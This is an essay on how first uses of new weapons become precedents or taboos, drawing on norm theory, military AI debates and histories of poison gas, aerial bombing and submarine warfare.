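# How First Uses of AI in War May Become Precedents or Taboos

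## Norms, taboos and precedents in war

When an armed force first uses a new weapon or method, other governments may copy it, or they may reject it and try to ban it. Anti-personnel landmines spread through the world's armies and stayed in ordinary use for decades before more than a hundred states agreed to ban them in 1997. Drones that fire missiles were rare at the start of this century, and dozens of states now own them. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Political scientists have studied such histories for about thirty years, mostly as a question about norms. Since the 2010s, some of them have studied artificial intelligence in the same way. Armed forces have used AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran to steer weapons or find targets for them.

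### What the terms mean

A norm is a shared standard of what a group of actors, here mostly states, may or may not do. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) stress that the standard is moral, so people who break it meet disapproval, not just surprise. When that disapproval attaches to a weapon and whoever uses it, scholars call it stigma. Calling a standard a norm does not imply approval of it. Norms once supported slavery, because slaveholders and many other people thought it proper. Norms can also permit actions. For example, soldiers may shoot at enemy soldiers, and hardly anyone asks them to explain why.

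A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat the act as unthinkable and do not weigh it case by case. Tannenwald (1999) adopted the word in *The Nuclear Taboo* because political and military leaders were already using it about nuclear weapons. She concedes that in the early years the norm against using them was too weak to be called a taboo.

Much of the debate about taboos is over what else might explain restraint. Tannenwald defines a taboo as the belief that an act is wrong, which is different from the fact that nobody does it. A weapon can also go unused because it is scarce or hard to use, or because no war has suited it. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment, found that American respondents had only a weak aversion to nuclear strikes and judged them mostly by their military usefulness. If leaders think the same way, a taboo explains less of the long record of nuclear non-use than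 it seems to.

The usual rival explanation for nuclear restraint is deterrence, the fear that the victim or its allies will strike back. Tannenwald responds by looking for cases that this fear cannot explain. The United States held back when nobody else had a usable nuclear arsenal, and Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982. But governments can have other selfish reasons for holding back. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) describes governments that are "self-deterred" because they worry that if they use the weapon now, others will feel free to use it in a later crisis. That is a calculation about precedent, not moral revulsion, but a historian reading cabinet minutes might have trouble telling the two apart.

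Laws are also distinct from norms. Tannenwald found a strong norm against using nuclear weapons even though, when she wrote, no treaty explicitly outlawed their use and the World Court had declined in 1996 to say whether a state could lawfully use them if its survival were at stake. Conversely, Stimmer (2025) points out in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation* that a legal rule may not influence behaviour enough to be a norm.

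A precedent is an earlier act that others cite or copy as a reason why the same act is permitted. First use means the first time anyone uses a weapon or method in conflict, though nuclear strategists often use the term more narrowly for one side's opening use within a particular war. Tannenwald counts only dropping or launching a weapon as use, and excludes tests and threats. This definition is harder to apply to software that ranks targets for somebody else to bomb than to a bomb itself, and some disagreements about who first used AI in war result from this difficulty. Normalization is the process by which repeated, unpunished use makes a practice seem ordinary. Unlike a precedent, which can be a single act, normalization takes many acts, and nobody has to cite them.

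### Two accounts of how norms arise

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a three-stage life cycle for norms, which begins with persuasion. People with strong convictions, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to convince governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Their example from war is Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Armies at the time treated captured medical staff as spoils. Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade commanders that they could spare medics and the wounded and still win. Their campaign led to the first Geneva Convention.

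If enough states adopt a norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade follows, in which other governments adopt it with little pressure at home. They want to look legitimate or fit in, or their leaders want the esteem of other leaders. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage in the 82 years from 1848 to 1930, and some 48 more did in the next twenty years. Support for a landmine ban grew faster. About sixty states backed a ban by May 1997, and by December, by Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 124 had signed the treaty. It also matters which states join. France and Britain, which both made landmines, began supporting the ban in the middle of that year. The norm spread even though the United States stayed out.

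In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop discussing it. Few officers today, for example, debate whether to spare medics. Many norms never reach this stage, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has a good theory of why tipping happens when it does. The one-third figure comes from a handful of cases, too few to use as a forecast for AI weapons.

This account deals almost entirely with public campaigns, conferences and treaties. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, object that armed forces also create norms through what they do without deliberation. For example, an engineer might decide how many seconds an operator will have to stop a missile. An instructor then teaches crews to trust the display, a commander finds that the arrangement works, and the ministry orders more of the systems. None of them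 has taken a position on what is right in war, but together they have set a standard that the next design will start from.

Bode and Huelss call such standards procedural norms. These concern what is efficient or workable in an organisation, whereas fundamental norms, such as human rights, concern what is morally right. Bode and Huelss's central claim is that procedural norms can shape fundamental ones. A method that keeps a country's own soldiers out of danger is first adopted because it is efficient, but the public may come to see it as morally right. Bode and Huelss also allow for resistance to autonomous weapons within the military. Armies are built around control, and officers have often disliked handing attack decisions to software; the US military cancelled several autonomous weapon programmes after spending heavily on them.

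Customary international law requires a general practice that states accept as law. Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, argues that practices surrounding drones and autonomous weapons fall well short of this standard because they are neither uniform nor widespread, and armed forces keep some of them hidden. These practices can still change what governments regard as normal.

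The two accounts disagree about what should count as a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink define norms separately from behaviour so that they can ask whether a norm changed what anyone did. If a norm is just what armies routinely do, it cannot also explain why they do it. Bode and Huelss would reply that researchers who wait for public argument will miss the period in which the standard forms. The strength of their case depends on showing that states have come to regard a practice as proper, not just that they follow it. The most direct evidence comes from UN talks on autonomous weapons. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, found that participants ignored existing weapons that already reduce people's role, distanced themselves from them or spoke well of them, but did not scrutinise them. That looks like acceptance, although some delegations may only have wanted to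 keep a difficult negotiation short.

Bernstein, Glas and Laurence, in *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics*, try to join research on norms with research on practices by keeping the two separate and asking how each changes the other. They describe four scenarios. In one, norms and practices fit tightly and little changes. In another, people depart from the usual practice by accident and the departure sticks. In a third, new skills or tools open a gap between what people do and what they profess. In the last, people contest a norm on purpose. Military AI seems to fit the scenario of a widening gap best. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, traces this gap from the first automated air defence systems to today's targeting software. Governments have repeatedly endorsed human control (the degree to which a person understands, decides on and can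 stop a particular use of force) in declarations. She concludes that over the same decades they have come to accept less and less of it, though no one intended this.

### What a first use can set off

A first use of a weapon in war can set a precedent. It shows rivals whether the weapon works. Before that, they have only tests and manufacturers' claims to go on. If other governments protest weakly or not at all, the next user can expect less damage to its reputation and can point to the first user if anyone complains. Stimmer notes that governments that dislike an act have a reason to say so publicly, to stop it from becoming a precedent that binds them later. Bode and Huelss expect that once one armed force has adopted autonomous weapons, others will feel pressure to follow because of the perceived advantage. As each new user trains crews and writes doctrine around the weapon, it becomes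 harder to give up.

The same event can also work as a shock, but only if people see the harm. Dunant saw it in person at Solferino, and the landmine campaigners showed photographs of what mines do to a body. Advocates then need to use the harm to argue against the weapon. Finnemore and Sikkink report a finding by Keck and Sikkink that such arguments spread best when they concern bodily injury to innocent people and when few steps lie between the act and the injury. The advocates also need an organisation and some governments willing to listen. If they succeed, states write a rule, which helps the norm spread because it defines what counts as a violation and gives everyone the same thing to condemn.

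A breach can even strengthen an existing rule. Lesch, a political scientist in Frankfurt, studied what happened after the UN Committee against Torture found that two countries had violated the ban on torture. The committee later issued a general comment that restated the ban more firmly and made clear that it allows no exceptions. If the committee had not challenged the violations, they might have counted as precedents.

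One event can both set a precedent and contribute to a taboo, among different people or at different times. Sandholtz and Stiles, in *International Norms and Cycles of Change*, treat norm change as an endless cycle in which behaviour provokes disputes, the disputes alter the rules, and the altered rules govern later behaviour. An army can copy a weapon in months, but a ban may take decades, as it did with landmines, so anyone who judges a first use after five years will tend to find a precedent.

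### Telling them apart

To identify norms, researchers mostly rely on what governments say about an act. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which explained at length in the 1990s why it had to keep landmines in South Korea. It would not have needed to explain this without an emerging norm against mines. But a justification is ambiguous evidence, because a government can profess support for a rule while weakening it. *Rhetorical Adaptation and Resistance to International Norms* (2017) describes states that use a norm's own content to resist it.

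Stimmer splits every justification into a frame, the norm a government invokes, and a claim, the action it says should follow. "Torture is prohibited" is a frame, and "therefore stop waterboarding" is a claim. Governments may agree on both, one or neither, and she argues that agreement on the frame makes an interpretation last. Almost every state can accept the frame that humans must control the use of force, but they may still disagree over whether an operator with ten seconds to approve a strike is exercising control, so a unanimous declaration may settle very little.

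A government may hide a first use because it expects condemnation, which suggests that a norm exists, or because it wants to protect a technical advantage, which does not. Continued secrecy after rivals have the technology would point to the first motive. Secrecy also limits what outsiders can study. Bode told Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, that her team relies heavily on brochures and informal conversations, and that it learned most about some air defence systems after those systems had shot at their own side, because people then began to talk.

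Condemnation counts for more when it comes from allies or involves some loss. Silence is harder to interpret. Stimmer treats it as indecision while there are several rival interpretations, and as tacit approval once one of them is becoming dominant. Duck of Minerva's *What is Happening to the Non-Intervention Norm?* likewise treats silence about a violation as a sign that the norm is weakening, and open approval as the possible start of a new one.

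When a second army adopts a method, it may be following a precedent set by the first, or both may simply have obtained the same cheap components. The case for a precedent is much stronger if the second army cites the first or buys the same system. Tracking one practice over several years also helps. A practice has been normalized if a government first denies it, later admits it with excuses, and eventually stops explaining it. Governments are also silent about an act under a strong taboo, because everyone considers it unthinkable, but in that case the act is not taking place.

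### Three kinds of military system

Public debate about AI in war often conflates systems that raise different questions. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The usual example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies over an area, searches for radar signals and dives into their source. Whoever launches it does not choose the particular radar. Targeting support software proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. The best-known American example is Project Maven, which picks out possible targets in imagery and other sensor data. With remote control, which needs no AI, a person chooses the target and fires from a distance, as the crews of American armed drones have done in strikes on suspected terrorists.

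A person approves the target when a targeting support system is used but not when an autonomous weapon is, though how much judgment that approval involves varies widely. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whose scale Bode and Huelss use, distinguishes five levels of human supervision. At one level, a person deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack, while at another, a program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it. Operators who approve everything a targeting support system suggests within seconds may have little more say than they would with an autonomous weapon. Tannenwald observes that a taboo on one kind of weapon can shield other weapons from criticism, and a ban confined to autonomous weapons could shield targeting software in the same way.

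Governments do not agree on definitions either. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive uses roughly the definition given above. British doctrine of 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction". The Harpy would fail that test, so the two allies could have watched the same Harpy attack and disagreed about whether the weapon was autonomous. Some machines also have more than one mode. The SGR-A1, a sentry gun that South Korea has used at its border with the North, has heat and motion sensors and an automatic firing system. Bode and Huelss could not establish how easily soldiers can switch it to fire on its own. If soldiers did so, a first use could take place without anyone outside the unit knowing.

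## Poison gas: banned, used, then shunned

Governments agreed to ban one form of poison gas sixteen years before the first big gas attack. The ban failed when war came, and armies used gas for most of the First World War. The great powers have hardly used it against each other in battle since, and scholars disagree about how much the ban mattered after the war.

### The 1899 declaration

In July 1899, delegates at a peace conference in The Hague promised not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases", although no army had such a shell. The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* bound the parties only in wars among themselves, and it ceased to apply once a state outside the agreement joined the fighting. Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval strategist in the American delegation, objected that nobody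 could yet prove gas shells inhumane or needlessly cruel. The United States stayed out, and Britain joined only in August 1907 (UK Foreign Office, 1907). Opponents of an early ban on autonomous weapons make an argument similar to Mahan's when they accuse campaigners of exaggerating harms that nobody has seen.

The political scientists Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the other delegates accepted the declaration largely because they thought it did not matter much. A ban was hard to justify when armies did not have the weapon, but the delegates could sign it easily because they were giving up nothing their armies relied on.

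The delegates also borrowed from an older rule, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which prohibited small exploding bullets and condemned weapons that add uselessly to the suffering of disabled men. Their text refers to it. Scholars use the term grafting for winning support for a new prohibition by tying it to one already accepted. A separate convention from the same conference forbade poison and poisoned weapons. In *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism*, the legal historian Vec (2017) examined what European lawyers wrote about the poison rule before 1915 and found that most had wells, food and rivers in mind. Frantz Despagnet, a professor in Bordeaux, was unusual in comparing poisoned air to poisoned water.

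### Ypres and its defenders

France used a non-lethal irritant gas in August 1914. The German army fired chemical shells on the Western Front that October and at the Russians at Bolimów in January 1915, but the chemicals did not work, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers under the chemist Fritz Haber opened nearly 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 170 tonnes of chlorine over the Allied trenches. ChemistryViews reports more than 1,100 dead and 7,000 injured. The gas shattered two French divisions, but the German command had expected little from it and failed to exploit the gap.

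German officials and lawyers later offered several arguments that the attack was legal. Read literally, the 1899 declaration did not cover gas cylinders, because a cylinder is not a projectile. For the gas shells that followed, German jurists cited the declaration's phrase "sole object" to argue that a shell was allowed if it also threw out fragments or if its main purpose was to put the enemy out of action. They also denied that gas was "poison" in the sense of the Hague rules. Germany also maintained that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with howitzers. An older German military doctrine, set out in a General Staff manual in 1902, underlay these arguments. It held that necessity in war could override law.

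The most revealing argument about the norm was Germany's claim that it used gas only in reprisal, because France had used it first. Historians reject this, because Germany wanted to use gas anyway. But Vec points out that a reprisal is a response to someone else's illegal act, so any state that claims one concedes that the rule is in force. In 1918 the jurist Josef Kohler argued instead from precedent, saying that the prohibition had lapsed because both sides had used gas.

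Few people objected at the time. The British commander, Sir John French, complained in a dispatch that the enemy had broken its Hague commitments, and Lord Kitchener spoke against the attack in the House of Lords. But specialists have found no French protest, and the French mostly discussed how to catch up. Austro-Hungarian newspapers mostly left out gas attacks by either side, probably in part to avoid alarming soldiers. The first formal protest that Vec identifies came from the International Committee of the Red Cross in February 1918. The Allies replied that their use of gas was a reprisal.

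Other countries quickly copied Germany's use of gas. Britain released chlorine at Loos in September 1915, France made its own cloud attack in February 1916, and Austria-Hungary and the United States later used gas too. A common estimate is that gas caused 1.3 million casualties during the war, including about 90,000 deaths, though Jones's *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* cites a much lower figure of about half a million victims. Gas became less effective as masks improved, even as armies used more of it.

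An observer in 1918 who applied the usual tests (whether rivals copied the act and whether anyone protested) would have called the gas attack at Ypres a precedent. The only sign to the contrary was that governments on both sides kept using the language of the ban to excuse breaking it.

### How the ban came back

Richard Price wrote the best-known account of the gas taboo. He calls it a genealogy, a method he takes from Nietzsche and Foucault. A genealogy traces how people built a moral category over time, including by accident, without assuming that the category follows from the nature of the thing. Price argues that neither the horror of gas nor its military weakness is enough to explain why states shunned it. States also had a pre-war ban to return to, and they had come to see gas as different from other weapons.

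The first post-war step was a clause in the Treaty of Versailles that forbade Germany to make or import poison gas, on the ground that its use was already prohibited. Meanwhile, chemical manufacturers and the gas branches of the American and British armies were campaigning for tariffs and for their own survival. They exaggerated what gas would do in the next war, and opponents of gas repeated the same frightening stories to argue against it. The public came to dread gas raids on cities, and this fear helped put a ban back on the agenda, contrary to what the lobby wanted.

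At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like high explosive and forbid its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes pushed through a total ban instead. According to Price and Tannenwald, he would have settled for the weaker rule if anyone had resisted strongly. No one did, because the delegates thought they were only restating the Hague declaration and the Versailles clause, and because the treaty left them free to prepare for gas warfare. The treaty never came into force, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 reused its wording, including the statement that the civilised world had "justly condemned" gas, and extended the ban to bacteriological weapons.

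The protocol banned the use of gas but did not forbid states to make or store it. France, Britain, the Soviet Union and others ratified it with reservations that bound them only towards other parties and let them reply in kind if an enemy used gas against them. In effect, they promised only not to use gas first. The United States did not ratify until 1975. In the debate over ratification, Senator David Reed had complained that the ban would force Americans to shoot and bayonet "the next savage race" they fought, instead of blinding its soldiers for an hour and disarming them.

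Price and Tannenwald conclude that the interwar agreements would have been unlikely without the declaration of 1899. Nobody can test that, and the suffering of the trenches might have led to a ban anyway. But gas caused only about 1% of the war's military deaths. Artillery killed far more men, and no conference tried to abolish it. There must be another reason why gas was singled out, and a good possibility is that diplomats already had a text they could copy.

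The total ban was also more practical than the experts' version. Any use of gas breaches a total ban, whereas a ban only on using gas against cities would have led to an argument after every attack about who was nearby. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, treat "no gas" as a model of a limit simple enough that everyone can tell whether an army has crossed it. They argue that ambiguous agreements risk a slide into widespread use.

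### Why the main powers held back in the Second World War

Nazi Germany murdered prisoners with gas in its extermination camps, but Germany and its main enemies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield. Historians usually give three reasons: each side threatened to retaliate, governments and publics abhorred gas, and the armies were not ready to use it. Some writers add that gas was not a very good weapon.

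Deterrence explains much of the restraint in using gas. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of enemy reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies in wartime. Price and Tannenwald, however, point to cases in which that fear was weak or absent. Their main case is the American campaign against Japan, where they see no threat of retaliation and where gas would have been highly effective against soldiers dug into caves and tunnels. They also list later wars, including Korea, Algeria and Vietnam, although American troops did use large amounts of tear gas in Vietnam.

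The Japanese example is ambiguous evidence of a taboo. The historian Schmidt notes that American planners drew up plans to use gas in an invasion of Japan's home islands and found that they would need far more than they had. The plans count against the idea that gas had become unthinkable in Washington, and the shortage offers a possible reason for restraint that is practical rather than moral.

Price and Tannenwald have a better argument against explaining the restraint by deterrence alone. Both sides burned cities with incendiary bombs and sank merchant ships, although each could expect the same in return. Price and Tannenwald argue that fear of reprisal stopped them only with gas because two decades of treaties and speeches had marked gas as a threshold, so leaders expected crossing it to change the war. This is compatible with most of what Scharre and Lamberth say, since both sides may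 have held back out of fear but chosen gas as the limit because of the ban.

Gas had military drawbacks, but they do not explain why governments prohibited it, since armies abandon useless weapons without a treaty. It depended on the wind, it was hard to transport, and masks worked well against it. These drawbacks may explain why a general facing a well-equipped army preferred high explosive. But soldiers never agreed that gas was useless. Military staffs often assessed it favourably, and the opening at Ypres suggests what it could do to unprotected troops.

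Armies were unprepared for gas warfare partly because officers who expected gas to stay illegal had little reason to train with it or plan around it. The ban therefore probably had much of its effect in peacetime, before anyone had to make a decision in battle. Military culture mattered too. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared gas with bombing and submarine warfare, and traced countries' choices about using them to the habits of their armed forces.

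In July 1944 Winston Churchill appears to have been keen to start gas warfare against Germany. He asked for a study of gas attacks, which means he was weighing their use case by case, and a taboo is supposed to rule that out. The Chiefs of Staff advised against using gas for the time being, and he accepted their advice but was not convinced. Schmidt suggests that the Chiefs may have overstated how ready the Allies were, so that gas would seem available if needed while they argued against using it immediately. Germany had nerve gas, which Allied intelligence knew almost nothing about. It held back from using the weapon even though its enemies could not match it, but German leaders may not have known they had this advantage.

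In 1944, a threat of retaliation backed the norm that had kept gas marginal in military planning, and neither seems sufficient on its own.

### Ethiopia and China

The restraint did not extend to everyone. Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36, although it had accepted the Geneva Protocol. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas against Chinese forces from 1937. Neither victim could retaliate in kind, and few of their soldiers had good protection, so these cases fit both the deterrence and the military-usefulness explanations for restraint.

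Price and Tannenwald note that Italian officials justified using gas by arguing that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy "of the rank of a civilized nation", rather than by reviving the German argument that gas was humane. Italy was exploiting an old boundary. The Hague declaration had applied only among its parties, at a time when helping to regulate war was one mark of a "civilised" state. After Ethiopia, some observers expected every army to use gas in the next European war. Others thought that colonial wars followed different rules, and the events of 1939–45 bore them out. A first use against a weak opponent can therefore leave a norm intact among the strong while making its protection their privilege.

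### Violation, denial and the 1993 convention

In the 1980s Iraq used gas against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish population. It admitted nothing until 1988, the last year of its war with Iran. Even then its leaders said they supported the general rule against gas and had acted in self-defence. The foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told his critics they were "living on a civilized continent", a bitter reversal of the Italian argument. Other governments responded weakly to Iraq's use of gas.

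Price and Tannenwald compare Iraq, which did not dare admit using gas in the 1980s, with Germany, which openly argued in 1915 that gas was an acceptable way to fight. Senator Reed had also argued that gas was humane. Price told BackStory, in *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, that when users refused to acknowledge their attacks, they helped, in a curious way, to mark gas as aberrant. Iraq was unlikely to be protecting a technical secret, since gas weapons were seventy years old by then.

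The strongest institutional response to gas, the Chemical Weapons Convention, came after Iraq's attacks. States signed it in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. It closed the main gaps in the Geneva Protocol by forbidding states to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, and requiring them to destroy what they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check compliance. It has 193 member states; Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023. Price attributes the convention to the reaction against Iraq, but negotiators had begun work before Iraq's first large attacks, and the end of the Cold War made agreement much easier.

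Several Arab governments objected to the convention because it would require them to give up one kind of weapon of mass destruction while Israel and other states kept nuclear weapons. Price and Tannenwald regard this as a sign of the taboo's strength, since the dispute had moved from whether states may use gas to whether they may own it.

In August 2013 a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed about 1,400 people, according to the figure Price uses. In *The World's Red Line*, Price (2013) observes that the attack made outside powers ready to act when more than 100,000 casualties in Syria's civil war had not. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to give up its stocks. In a blog post that autumn, Price (2013) argued that the attack was reinforcing the taboo. Both sides in the war denied having used gas, the outcry was far greater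 than it had been over Iraq's use of gas, and he saw no sign that other governments wanted to copy the attack.

Price made that judgement early, before investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible for a 2017 sarin attack and the OPCW attributed several chlorine attacks to its air force. In 2021 the member states suspended Syria's voting rights. Price was right that other states did not follow Syria's example, but neither condemnation nor its own denials stopped Syria from using gas. A government can easily deny an attack. Its denial may show that it still fears the stigma, but may also let it go on using the weapon while others argue over the evidence.

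Other critics asked whether the world was defending the wrong norm. The political scientist John Mueller doubted that gas was worse than rifle fire, and others pointed out that gas caused only a small share of the deaths. Price concedes that gas is not necessarily a more horrible way to die and that the taboo makes "conventional" weapons look more legitimate. But he sees no evidence that governments would have done more about the other deaths if they had cared less about gas.

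### Tear gas in Ukraine

The current test involves CS, a milder chemical that many police forces use as tear gas. It irritates the lungs, skin and eyes but does not normally kill. The convention lets states use it for policing at home but forbids it as a method of warfare, so whether the "no gas" rule applies to CS depends on who is using it and for what.

In November 2024 the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had separately found CS tear gas in a grenade and a soil sample from a Ukrainian trench. The OPCW (2025) then found it in every grenade its team received from three more incidents. A third report, in June 2025, identified traces in seven samples, including the remains of a drone, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*. None of the reports identified who had used the gas. The organisation's task was to establish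 whether the grenades had been at the front, and it said it had no mandate to find out where they came from, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*.

In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation of the September 2024 attack, carried out with OPCW help. It is the first to link the use of CS to Russian forces, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The evidence includes a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel showing a grenade falling on Ukrainian soldiers. Ukraine alleges about 14,000 similar incidents, 3,000 of which left troops needing medical care. Ukraine is a party to the war, so its totals call for caution, but the OPCW has said that Ukraine's handling of evidence meets OPCW standards, as Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian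 troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and imposed sanctions over it.

Russia responds as Price would expect, by denying the American charge. Its envoy to the OPCW called the Telegram post a fabrication and says Russia regularly sends the organisation data on Ukrainian use of toxic chemicals (RIA Novosti, 2026). Ukraine says its forces do not use riot control agents. Condemnation has been fairly broad. *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (Fenbert, 2026) describes a joint call for an immediate end to the practice.

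Lower in the chain of command, however, Russian battalion commander Vladislav Vodolazsky claimed in May 2023 to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. He apparently did not expect disgrace for saying so. If Ukraine's count is even roughly right, tear gas has become a routine trench weapon for some Russian units, though the norm against it still governs what Moscow says in public, where it continues to deny using it. This is worrying because irritant gas was used in 1914, before chlorine, and Germany cited French use of gas to excuse its attack at Ypres. Ukraine has now asked the OPCW to go beyond documenting chemical use and identify the people responsible, according to Ukrinform (2026).

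## Bombing, submarines and blinding lasers: limits set early

The delegates who outlawed gas shells at The Hague in 1899 also banned bombing from balloons. Other governments later tried to hold submarines to the old rules of naval war, and in 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people. Each limit came before armed forces had much experience with the weapon. The limits on bombing and submarines collapsed in both world wars, while the laser ban has held so far.

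### Bombing before 1939

The balloon ban ran for only five years. Balloons drifted and their crews could not aim, but the delegates expected steerable airships would soon be accurate enough to make a ban unnecessary. Britain refused to ratify the ban. Lord Wolseley, a senior British commander, was urging the army to explore bombing from balloons because better weapons could make up for smaller numbers.

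By the second Hague conference, in 1907, several governments had changed their minds. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and opposed extending the ban. Britain now favoured an extension because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. Scharre and Lamberth write that the conference renewed the ban. However, states did not generally ratify the renewal. The conference also extended the existing rule against bombarding undefended towns to attacks "by whatever means", a phrase meant to include attacks from the air.

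An Italian pilot carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane in November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire in Libya. In the First World War all the major belligerents bombed enemy cities. German airships and aeroplanes made 78 raids on Britain and killed about 1,400 people. But governments still seemed to need an excuse for bombing. When French aircraft first bombed German factories on a large scale in 1915, France explained that the factories made poison gas.

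In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which no government adopted. The draft prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians and required a crew not to attack a military target if it could not hit it without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, though, a crew could bomb a town if it had good reason to think that the troops gathered there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. No crew could have applied that test with confidence from the air.

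At the disarmament conference of 1932–34, the United States made the simpler proposal of abolishing bombers altogether. This would have been a clear rule, much like "no gas", but the conference rejected it, partly because some delegates feared that a country could turn its civil aircraft to military use. Meanwhile, European air forces were bombing rebels in their countries' colonies. In 1938, a year after German and Italian aircraft destroyed much of the Basque town of Guernica, the League of Nations unanimously declared the intentional bombing of civilians illegal.

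### How restraint ended in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, Britain, France and Germany accepted an appeal from US President Franklin Roosevelt not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the 1907 rule protected only undefended towns and that Warsaw had defences. Poland could do little in return, but Britain had a bomber force, and for some months the British and German air forces did not bomb each other's cities.

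In the usual account, this restraint ended by mistake. On 24 August 1940, German crews sent to bomb an oil terminal hit London instead. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and on 7 September Germany sent 300 bombers to London and began the Blitz, a nine-month bombing campaign against British cities. World History Encyclopedia's *London Blitz* gives this version. Scharre and Lamberth use it to argue that accident, miscalculation and emotion drove the escalation, and that neither side had decided attacking cities was in its interest.

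Scharre and Lamberth say that Britain widened its bombing in response to the German attack on Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, but the dates do not support this very well. According to an essay on OUPblog, British aircraft bombed the German city of Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May, and from then on struck targets in or near German towns on every night that conditions allowed. A Shepherd Express review of a book by the historian Richard Overy says that British officers had already concluded in August 1939 that it was "clearly illegal" to bomb a populated area in the hope of hitting a legitimate target.

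Germany did not need the raid on Berlin as a reason to attack London either. The OUPblog essay says that bombs had been falling in and around the city since mid-August, and that German commanders had already ordered the September raids to prepare for an invasion. German propaganda called the first September raid vengeance because people in western Germany, after weeks of sheltering every night, were demanding reprisals.

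HistoryNet argues that the Germans bombed London on purpose on 24 August. On 7 August the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, wrote in his diary of a planned attack on England that would include a first "taste test" for London, and his later entries mention no mistake. The diary is good evidence that Nazi leaders meant to bomb London, but it does not establish what orders the crews had that night, and Goebbels did not command the air force. Hitler had told the air force to concentrate on military targets and had reserved for himself any decision to order terror attacks in reprisal.

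Overy's view that Britain struck first has critics too. A reviewer of *The Bombing War* in Times Higher Education regards the German bombardment of Warsaw and Rotterdam as plain aggression against civilians, but allows that small and incompetent British raids may have provoked Hitler into the Blitz. The bombing of London on 24 August, accidental or not, probably affected when the escalation happened more than whether it did.

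Scharre and Lamberth have a better explanation, which is that the limit itself was unclear. Both air forces were supposed to attack only military targets, but docks, factories and railway yards were in cities, and bombers often missed by a long way. Each government could think that it was keeping to the rule and that the other had broken it. Scharre and Lamberth borrow the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, a limit so obvious that enemies can settle on it without talking. Unlike "no gas", "only the military parts of cities" was not a focal point.

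The Blitz killed about 43,000 people. The Royal Air Force estimated that Allied bombing later destroyed at least 40% of each of more than twenty German cities. States did not formally agree on a set of rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977, in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those that treat a whole city as a single target. By then some air forces had guided bombs, so they could comply with the rule more often.

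### Submarines and merchant ships

Russia proposed a ban on submarines in 1899, but the conference voted it down. Most delegates thought of submarines as short-range vessels for defending coasts. Submarines therefore fell under rules written for surface warships. A warship could attack an enemy warship without warning, but it had to warn a merchant ship and give it a chance to surrender. It could sink the merchant ship only in some circumstances, and only after making sure the crew was safe.

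A submarine could hardly do this, because it had no room for another ship's crew and relied on hiding. Once it surfaced to give a warning, even a merchant ship could ram it or sink it with a small gun. Britain began arming merchant ships in 1913 and told Parliament that the guns were purely defensive, but it instructed crews to fire on any submarine pursuing them with obvious hostile intent. This made it hard to say whether the ships were still civilian.

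German submarines mostly followed the rules in the first months of the First World War. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, in effect a blockade. Germany replied in February 1915 by announcing that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused, partly because it thought submarines could not follow the rules in practice.

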